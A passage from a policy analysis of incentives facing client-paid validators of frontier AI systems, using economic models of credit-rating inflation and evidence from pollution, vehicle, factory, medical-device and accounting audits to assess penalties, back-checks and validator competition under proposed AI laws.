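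Developers can shop for a favourable report because outsiders see only the approval. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models a market in which investors can't tell which rating agencies a seller has approached. If a hospital knew that three validators had examined a chatbot but the developer had published only one report, it could ask about the other two. The FRONTIER Act would make an unfavourable report harder to hide, because officials would receive it at the same time as the developer.

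### When reputation keeps a rater honest

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the agencies are honest and the seller chooses among their ratings. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) add the possibility that agencies lie, and ask when fear for their reputation will stop them.

An issuer is selling an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one sometimes does. The rating agency posts its fee, examines the investment and forms a view that is right more often than not. It then shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a bad rating.

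Some investors are "trusting" and take a rating at face value, while "sophisticated" investors understand the agency's incentives and discount the rating accordingly. If the investment defaults, everyone can see whether the agency lied. An agency that lied loses all its future business, but one that made an honest mistake goes unpunished. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is somewhat extreme to assume everyone can detect a lie, because even after a default it is hard to prove that an agency misled anyone.

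An agency that believes an investment is bad will call it good if the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. Suppose its judgement is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. An investment it lies about then has an 18% chance of defaulting. If a default would lose the agency future profits worth $50 million, the expected cost of lying is $9 million, and the agency will lie for any higher fee.

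Honest ratings are therefore more likely when lies are often exposed, when future business is worth a lot compared with today's fee, and when few investors are trusting. Greater accuracy makes a lie more likely to be exposed, but it also makes trusting investors willing to pay more for a well-rated investment, which raises the fee an agency can charge for lying. So better tests for AI models won't necessarily make validators more honest.

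In the model's best-known result, two honest agencies can serve investors worse than one. When two agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors buy too much. With a single agency, the issuer can hide a bad rating but has no good one to show instead. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, because shopping for ratings would achieve nothing if every investor were sophisticated.

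The result is weaker evidence against competing validators than it first appears. Two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its ratings, so competition would be worth having if it made agencies honest. But it doesn't do so in a two-period version of the model, where agencies tell the truth in the first period only if they value the second period's profits more than the first's, whether there is one agency or two. The main model also treats accuracy as fixed, so it can't show whether competition would lead validators to invent better tests, which is the main reason Hadfield and Clark want competition.

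### A condition for passing a flawed system

Rating agencies in the model lie to earn today's fee. Most of the AI laws and bills either forbid fees that depend on the result or could easily do so, which leaves next year's contract as the main temptation. A simple condition describes the choice of a validator that has already found a serious flaw. Passing the system pays if

*s* × *V* > *d* × (*P* + *V*)

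Here *V* is the value of the client's future business, *s* is the chance that a strict report loses the client, *d* is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, and *P* is the penalty. The left side is the expected cost of being strict. The right side is the expected cost of a false pass, because a validator that is caught pays the penalty and also loses the business. For being strict to cost no more than a false pass, the penalty must be at least *V* × (*s*/*d* − 1).

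If a client's future business is worth $20 million and a strict report has a 50% chance of losing it, being strict costs the validator $10 million on average. These figures are illustrative, though $20 million is plausible for several years of very thorough audits.

| Chance that someone discovers a false pass | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $980 million |
| 5% | $180 million |
| 10% | $80 million |
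| 25% | $20 million |
| 50% | None |

At a 5% chance of discovery, a penalty of $180 million makes the validator indifferent, since 5% of the $200 million total loss is also $10 million. At 50%, losing the business is enough without a penalty. Officials can therefore do much to keep validators honest by raising the chance of discovery. If an oversight body rechecked one report in five and found 90% of the flaws that the validator had passed, the chance of discovery would be at least 18%, and the penalty needed would fall to about $36 million.

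A validator with other clients has more to lose if it is caught approving too easily. If it would lose ten clients worth $20 million each, a 5% chance of discovery gives an expected loss of $10 million, and no penalty is needed to deter it. But this assumes the other clients would leave. Some might stay with a lenient validator, or even prefer one, unless their own customers or the government objected.

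### The condition in frontier AI

Frontier AI has very few developers, and the June draft of the federal bill would have required audits of only four companies. Even a validator that worked for all four would lose only $80 million of future business if officials caught it approving too easily. At a 5% chance of discovery, it would still take a penalty of $120 million to deter it. The problem is much worse for a validator with one large client. Bolton and colleagues find in their model that a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for a client that brings it more business, whether through repeat work or larger deals.

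A shortage of validators has the opposite effect, at least for a while. Faveri and colleagues found in 2024 that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of qualified auditors. If only one IVO has room for another client, a developer that dislikes its report can't switch to another, and *s* is close to zero. Licensing more IVOs would give developers more choice, so a strict IVO would be more likely to lose clients. It could also lead to poorer training, because Faveri and colleagues expect the organisations that certify auditors to compete by offering cheaper and quicker certificates. A government that relied on those certificates would then license weaker validators without noticing.

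The chance of discovery depends on the type of failure. If a validator approves a chatbot whose safeguards users break within a week, the mistake will soon be public, but a false pass on biological weapons may never come to light. Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack, and investigators would trace half of such attacks back to the validator's mistake. The chance of discovery is then 0.5%, and the penalty needed to deter the validator is almost $2 billion. Penalties also deter less when they come late. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $180 million penalty ten years away is worth about $69 million today.

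No small validator could pay such sums. Unless it is insured, a firm with $10 million can lose only $10 million, however large the fine. The FRONTIER Act as introduced weakens the threat further by setting no fines for IVOs and protecting them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. If *P* is zero and the validator has one client, passing a flawed system is profitable whenever *s* is greater than *d*. American credit rating agencies had similar legal protection. They were exempt from one of the main liability rules for misleading statements about securities, and they won most of the cases against them by arguing that ratings were free speech. Bolton and colleagues think ending this immunity could make inflated ratings much more costly for the agencies.

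Legal benefits for approved developers increase the pressure on validators to approve. If approval helps a developer in court, as it can in Connecticut, the developer will pay more for it and be less willing to stay with a validator that withholds it. Legal rules can also make people who rely on approvals less likely to question them. Bolton and colleagues note that fund managers have less reason to examine an investment themselves when regulations require only a good rating. Similarly, a company buying an AI system might need a certificate to satisfy its lawyers and never ask how demanding the validator was.

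The people who write the reports may also have a personal reason to be lenient. An assessor who earns $200,000 may hope for a job at the developer that pays $700,000. A harsh report could spoil that chance, whereas a fine years later would fall on the validator, which the assessor might have left by then. People already move often between these organisations. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR emerged and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

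Such ties don't always encourage leniency. AVERI, the auditing institute, is led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors would love to see more accountability. A former employee may also know where a developer is likely to hide a problem, though the risk of leniency is greatest among assessors who want to go back to working for a developer.

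### Would the proposed safeguards be enough?

Supporters of competing validators know about these incentives and have several answers. The most important is that the government can revoke a validator's licence. Fathom wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" and praises the FRONTIER Act for letting officials remove a verifier whose work fails in practice. Hadfield and Clark rely on the same threat to stop regulators from competing to be the most lenient.

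Revocation removes only the validator's future business, which the condition already includes. With one client worth $20 million and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss from approving too easily is $1 million, compared with $10 million from being strict. Revocation is a much stronger threat when a validator has many clients, or when officials can see the failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

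Officials must also be willing to carry out the threat. If they would revoke a licence in only half the cases they discover, the threat would have half the deterrent effect. Hadfield and Clark say that a realistic threat requires enough business to support several validators, possibly with a limit on each one's market share, and clients who can switch fairly easily. These measures would make it less disruptive to close a bad validator. But a limit on market share leaves each validator with less to lose, and easier switching makes a strict report more likely to lose the client. If that likelihood rose from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter lenient reports, at a 5% chance of discovery, would rise from $180 million to $340 million. Officials could avoid some of this by letting developers switch only at fixed intervals, or only after explaining why.

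Reputation could also discourage easy approval, since a validator that approves dangerous models should eventually find that nobody values its approval. This depends on the same chance of discovery, and on readers who care whether an approval is accurate. Brundage expects that large companies buying AI models may demand audits to protect themselves from hidden risks. Such buyers resemble the sophisticated investors in the ratings model, because they lose money if the validator is wrong. They will probably keep validators honest about unreliable software. They have less reason to investigate whether a model might help a stranger build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

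A ban on fees that depend on the result has a clearer effect. Suppose a developer offers its validator a $2 million bonus for a pass. The bonus raises the validator's gain from approving a flawed system from $10 million to $12 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty needed to deter this rises from $180 million to $220 million. Banning the bonus only brings the penalty back to $180 million, because the developer can still hire someone else next year. In the ratings model, fees paid in advance remove the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings with the same client could bring it back.

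They also warn that charging fees in advance doesn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings, and recommend that agencies publish every rating a client has paid for. Even then, an issuer could sound out several agencies informally before hiring one. A developer could do the same with IVOs by asking each how it would test a model and what usually leads it to object.

Fixed fees can create another problem, because a validator that gets paid whatever it reports can save money by doing less work. In the ratings model, if agencies receive a fixed fee before choosing how much effort to make, they do the minimum, and issuers who expect this don't hire them. The danger is smaller for tools that a validator must build before it has any clients. A validator that avoids looking for a flaw also never faces the choice in the condition. It can approve the system sincerely and claim an honest mistake if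 the flaw is discovered later. Penalties that apply only to deliberate false passes would encourage validators not to look, so Bolton and colleagues recommend that regulators oversee the agencies' methods as well as their fees.

Finally, a public monopoly would have its own problems. A developer can't leave a government agency for a rival, so *s* is zero and the agency has no commercial reason to pass a flawed system. But the condition applies only to a validator that has found the flaw, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public engineers would have the incentives and support to invent the tests needed to find it. With poor tests, even an honest agency would issue false passes. Politicians can also press an agency to approve an important company's model, and the agency's staff may want industry jobs as much as a private validator's staff do.

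These arguments favour competition most where failures are common and visible. Fathom itself accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes for ordinary harms better than mandatory checks for catastrophic ones. In a voluntary scheme, a developer seeks approval mainly to impress customers, who may learn which validators to trust. Under a mandate, approval from any licensed validator satisfies the law, so a developer has a strong incentive to choose the most lenient. But a developer that dislikes a strict report can leave a voluntary scheme altogether. Anthropic, which would itself be a client, has asked for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, as Fathom reported in June.

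### Validators that refuse too much

Larger penalties would deter false passes but could also make validators reject sound systems. The condition above assumes the validator is certain of the flaw, but in practice it may only suspect one. If *q* is its estimate of the chance that a system has a serious flaw, it will refuse to approve when *q* × *d* × (*P* + *V*) is greater than *s* × *V*.

With the earlier figures and a 5% chance of discovery, a penalty of $180 million deters only a validator that is certain a system is flawed, so one that is 60% sure would still approve. A penalty of $980 million would make it refuse any system that it thought more than 20% likely to be flawed. If it examined 100 systems and put the chance just above 20% for each, it would refuse them all, although almost 80 were sound. That may be reasonable if a flaw could help someone start a pandemic, but wasteful if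 the worst outcome was a chatbot giving customers the wrong delivery date. Penalties should therefore depend on the harm that a false pass could cause.

A validator that can't lose its client has even less reason to approve. If *s* is zero and there is any penalty for a false pass, the validator's safest course is to refuse whenever it has any doubt. This could affect a public agency, or a private validator that the developer isn't allowed to replace. Wanting to keep a client does some good here, because it gives the validator a reason to investigate a doubt instead of just refusing.

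The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't specifically list demanding unnecessary safeguards as a ground for revoking an IVO's licence. Since an IVO can only recommend corrections, an overcautious one would mostly waste developers' money, and officials might start to ignore its warnings.

Wrongful refusals are easier to discover than false passes. A developer whose model is wrongly refused will complain, and has the staff and evidence to make its case. Nobody has the same reason to complain about a false pass, since the developer is content and the public doesn't know. An appeals process would therefore catch many wrongful refusals, but officials would have to look for false passes themselves. A developer whose model fails could also be allowed to hire a second validator to get a fair hearing, provided that both reports go to the government so that the developer can't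 hide the first.

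## What happened in other industries when client-paid auditors were checked?

Client-paid auditors turned out to be too lenient in most of the industries that researchers have studied. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent teams who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. A reform that changed who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The measured effects are smaller elsewhere, and researchers disagree about credit ratings.

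### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private firm, whose auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure the plant's air and water pollution and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. A plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity.

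On paper, the safeguards were stricter than those in most of the new AI laws. Each audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemical engineering and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If its reports were inaccurate, it could lose its certificate and its reports for other plants would become void. Ball proposed a similar rule for AI certifiers.

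*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. The regulator's staff reviewed most audits only as a formality. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably writing reports without taking all the measurements.

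The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random for the reform, and the others continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 on average.
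- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they didn't compete with the auditors they were checking.
- **Bonus:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

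Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reports with back-checks in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, with all air and water pollutants combined.

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
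| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. In the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The reform reduced the auditors' share to 39%, compared with 14% of the back-checks, so some auditors were still inventing numbers. The board could have noticed this clustering in the auditors' reports before paying for any back-checks. If nearly all of an AI validator's clients scored just on the safe side of a danger threshold, officials would have a similar reason to look more closely.

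Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. These firms clearly knew how to measure pollution, so more training or stricter credentials would have done little to improve their reports. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the reform worked simply by attracting better auditors.

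Pollution also fell, though less impressively. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

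Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the board enforced the limit. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer would be in a similar position under the FRONTIER Act if an IVO criticised its safeguards but the risk was not imminent, unless the regulations required it to act.

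Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. About 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a typical year, a problem that honest auditors can't fix. The researchers suspect that particularly dirty plants in the ordinary system were among those that submitted none.

### Which part of the reform worked?

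The trial can't show which parts of the reform mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would have worked alone. Auditors paid more but not checked could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. With back-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still have won clients. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old market price couldn't have afforded to take the measurements.

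The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants gradually fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, while reports from the ordinary plants barely changed. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. To explain the bonus formula, they had also shown each auditor how it scored their first-year readings, which may have had its own effect.

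The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. In the ordinary system, auditors whose clients had recently received a surprise back-check became more accurate, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Higher income doesn't explain the main result, because a firm that worked in both systems had the same total income whichever plant it was auditing.

No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of payment from a central pool. This matters for AI because a legislature may be tempted to adopt only the least controversial part of the Gujarat reforms. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to order back-checks but lets developers keep choosing their validators unless the regulations change that. The Gujarat trial did not test that combination. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

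### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. A garage therefore can't legally charge more for a pass, just as an IVO in California can't charge more for a favourable report. But most garages also do repairs, which can be worth over $2,000 a year for a single car. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so garages that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient.

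*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests by 11,423 licensed facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, or roughly one additional pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times that effect.

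Garages in busy areas might differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition shouldn't matter. Some organisations, such as universities and utilities, run facilities that test only their own vehicles, and these didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also didn't raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. But new garages, which still had to find customers, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

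The most useful comparison for AI is between cars whose tests were easier and harder for garages to manipulate. The test reads the car's computer. A mechanic can erase a recorded fault, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. New York let cars built from 1996 to 2000 pass with two incomplete self-checks but allowed newer cars only one, which made cheating much harder on the newer cars. Competition between garages raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Garages competing for the same customers at the same fixed price cheated less when the test was harder to manipulate.

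An AI validator would likewise have less room for leniency if it had to run a fixed set of tests and automatically record every answer than if it gave an overall expert opinion. But a developer can train a model to do well on fixed tests.

State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Leniency was still visible in the data for those years, although nobody knows how much worse it would have been without the audits.

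### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A smaller rival, Fitch, then expanded from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch had gained more market share.

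They found that ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A-minus. The figure was about one in nine when they compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances. Ratings also predicted bond prices and defaults less well as competition increased. In one of their calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P had rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it had rated as safe. That ratio fell to 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

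Shopping for ratings doesn't easily explain these results, since Moody's and S&P rated practically every bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had given the older agencies a reason to protect their reputations.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where companies deserved higher ratings anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out this kind of explanation, partly by predicting Fitch's later growth from its position in 1995. Because the finding is disputed, the evidence from credit ratings is much weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat trial.

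*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave governments' debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did. The effect of a new validator may therefore depend on how it competes. The paper also suggests that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

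### Who pays for a factory audit?

Companies that buy from factories abroad often require audits of working conditions. The buyer, the factory or the factory's agent may pay the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. It compared audits of the same supplier on different occasions and adjusted for the size and experience of the audit team.

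Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so a bad factory usually couldn't get a more lenient audit by offering to pay. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they couldn't show how many violations auditors missed in either case.

One likely reason the gap was so much smaller than in Gujarat is that clothing brands wanted accurate audits. A brand can lose customers if a supplier's factory burns down, whereas most of the people who breathed Gujarat's air never saw an audit report. The auditing firm also had to satisfy large buyers who sent it a great deal of work. There is no obvious equivalent of the brand when the danger is that a stranger will misuse an AI model.

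Besides payment, the makeup of the audit team influenced what auditors reported. They reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before, perhaps because that person had grown friendly with the managers or kept looking for the same things. Teams with more training in auditing reported more violations, but Short and colleagues found no clear effect of graduate degrees. These findings give officials licensing AI validators a reason to ask about specific training and to rotate the people on an audit, even if the firm stays the same.

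An audit paid for by someone other than the factory can still fail badly. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some of them couldn't escape because of locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

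Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Its official documents described an approved medical silicone, but it filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial one. PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body, the private validator that European law required for high-risk medical devices.

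According to *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017), TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of its implants and continue to monitor the company. The design on paper was acceptable. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. During that time, TÜV never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French officials established in 2010 that PIP had been using the industrial silicone.

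Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed after the fraud was discovered, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have detected the fraud from delivery notes and invoices, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers. Her argument is plausible, because a company that buys too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sells must be filling them with something else.

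In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. This gave notified bodies an incentive not to look, since one that never examines invoices is unlikely to find such evidence. The court left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, while French courts changed position more than once before a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

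The European Union had already begun to tighten the rules in 2013, when the European Commission recommended unannounced visits. A 2017 regulation, which took effect for medical devices in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and to test product samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

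TÜV could have failed even if it had no wish to please its client, because it checked a description of the product instead of the product and told the company when it was coming. An AI validator could make the same mistake by testing a model the developer had prepared for the test, while customers or the developer's own staff used a version with weaker safeguards. To detect this, the validator would need records of which version was running where.

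### What Andersen knew about Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited Enron, a Texan energy company, since the 1980s. It affirmed year after year that Enron's accounts fairly presented the company's finances under American accounting rules. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and the next month it went bankrupt.

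Enron had used partnerships to keep debts and bad investments out of its own accounts. The rules allowed this if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of a partnership's capital and could lose it. One partnership, Chewco, didn't qualify because part of the supposed outside investment was a loan backed by cash from a partnership that Enron had helped to fund. Andersen said Enron had concealed this arrangement. But Andersen knew that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran other partnerships that did business with Enron and so stood to gain from both sides of a deal.

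Some of Andersen's experts had seen problems. Carl Bass belonged to a group at the firm that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Bass objected to how Enron accounted for several deals, but the audit team in Houston didn't always follow the advice. In early 2001 Enron complained about Bass, and Andersen took Bass off its work for the company. Around the same time, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

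Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. By comparison, American officials fined Andersen $7 million in June 2001 for approving false accounts at another client, Waste Management.

After Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained. The risk to its reputation should have been a powerful deterrent, since Andersen audited more than 2,000 other public companies and stood to lose them all. But the partners in Houston, who had great influence over the audit, had more to gain from keeping Enron than the firm as a whole did. An AI validator with many clients could have the same weakness if the manager responsible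 for its largest developer could overrule its specialists.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a regulator for auditors of public companies and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. Independent directors, not the company's managers, must hire the auditor. If someone who worked on a company's previous audit becomes its chief executive or top finance official, the audit firm must wait a year before it can audit that company again. California's legislators dropped a similar restriction from AB 1405.

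The act didn't end the client-pays model. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American financial regulator, had supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress didn't adopt the idea. But the act gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, which made it harder for a company's managers to dismiss an auditor who disagreed with them. The new AI laws have no equivalent. Under most of them, the executives who want to release a model could also choose its validator.

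### Where private checking works

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries, including civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They divided each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked how involved government was in each step. Government was more involved when accidents could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. It also tended to do more in industries with only a few large companies.

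In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices such as mobile phones, private bodies collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials mainly judge those bodies. This division makes sense because a laboratory can test a phone against a written technical limit, and another can repeat the test on the same model.

Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the regimes was effective, so their comparison shows where governments have trusted private auditors but not whether that trust was justified. Heavy government involvement doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. American aviation officials let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work, and Boeing staff handled much of the assessment of a 737 MAX flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

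Differences within the other studies are better evidence of when private checking works. In Gujarat, private auditors reported fairly accurately when plants couldn't choose them and colleges rechecked their readings. Competition affected New York's garages less when cars were harder to pass fraudulently. Factory auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid. Even under Gujarat's ordinary system, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so a few clients apparently valued an honest report. They think reputation matters more in markets with a few large auditors, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight (Andersen is an obvious example).

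Frontier AI resembles aviation more than radio devices on most of the measures that Stein and colleagues used. It has few developers, its worst outcomes would harm outsiders, and verifying a developer's claims can require access to its most valuable secrets. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Under public supervision, private firms could do more of the governance and security audits and more of the tests that need only ordinary access to a model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private IVOs for all of this work, although the Under Secretary could order additional assessments.

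### What carries over to AI

Pollution readings are unusually easy to recheck. A college in Gujarat could take a sample from the same pipe or chimney as the auditor, send it to a laboratory and compare the result with the legal limit. If the limit was 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and the auditor had reported 140 but the college found 300, officials had strong evidence of a false pass within a few weeks. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but not usually by that much.

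Officials could recheck some AI audits in much the same way. If a validator reported that a model had refused 97% of dangerous requests, a second team could put the same requests to the model and count the refusals. This is easier in one respect than measuring smoke, because the second team can test an exact copy of the model. The developer would have to preserve the version that the validator examined, with the same safeguards and settings, and let the second team use it. Compliance audits could also be rechecked, because records such as meeting minutes stay the same unless someone alters them.

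A second team can't measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If its estimate differed from the validator's, officials couldn't use a laboratory reading to decide which was closer. If the estimates agreed, both teams might have relied on the same weak test. A back-check could still reveal that the validator had skipped an experiment, ignored a worrying result or described its evidence misleadingly. It could therefore catch the kind of dishonesty common in Gujarat more reliably than honest mistakes about a danger nobody has seen.

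This also limits the use of bonuses. Officials could pay validators more when their test scores matched those of the back-checkers, but validators would then have a reason to spend more time on tests that officials could easily repeat and less on looking for unfamiliar dangers. That was a minor worry in Gujarat, because the colleges measured the pollutants that the board wanted to control.

The small number of AI developers and IVOs is another obstacle. Random assignment worked in a market with about 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants, where the researchers could rank auditors by accuracy and easily replace one. If only three IVOs could assess the largest developers, each developer would soon have dealt with all of them, and an IVO could expect to get the same client back. Officials also wouldn't learn much from repeating the Gujarat trial on four or five developers, because differences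 between the companies would obscure the effect of the reform. They could run a larger trial among companies that use AI for everyday tasks such as hiring, where there are many more systems to audit and failures are easier to count.

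## What have audits of AI systems shown so far?

Early auditing of AI systems has mostly fallen short because companies skipped audits, standards were vague or auditors couldn't see enough. In New York City, very few of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit. Auditors of large online platforms in the European Union have reported breaches by the companies that paid them, but critics question how thoroughly they tested the algorithms. Evaluators of frontier models have openly criticised a developer's evidence and warned that their own methods might miss a serious danger. There is little direct evidence that auditors rubber-stamp systems, but hardly anyone has repeated an audit to check, as the colleges in Gujarat did.

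### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

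The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each race and sex, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from that group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a tool can't pass or fail the audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

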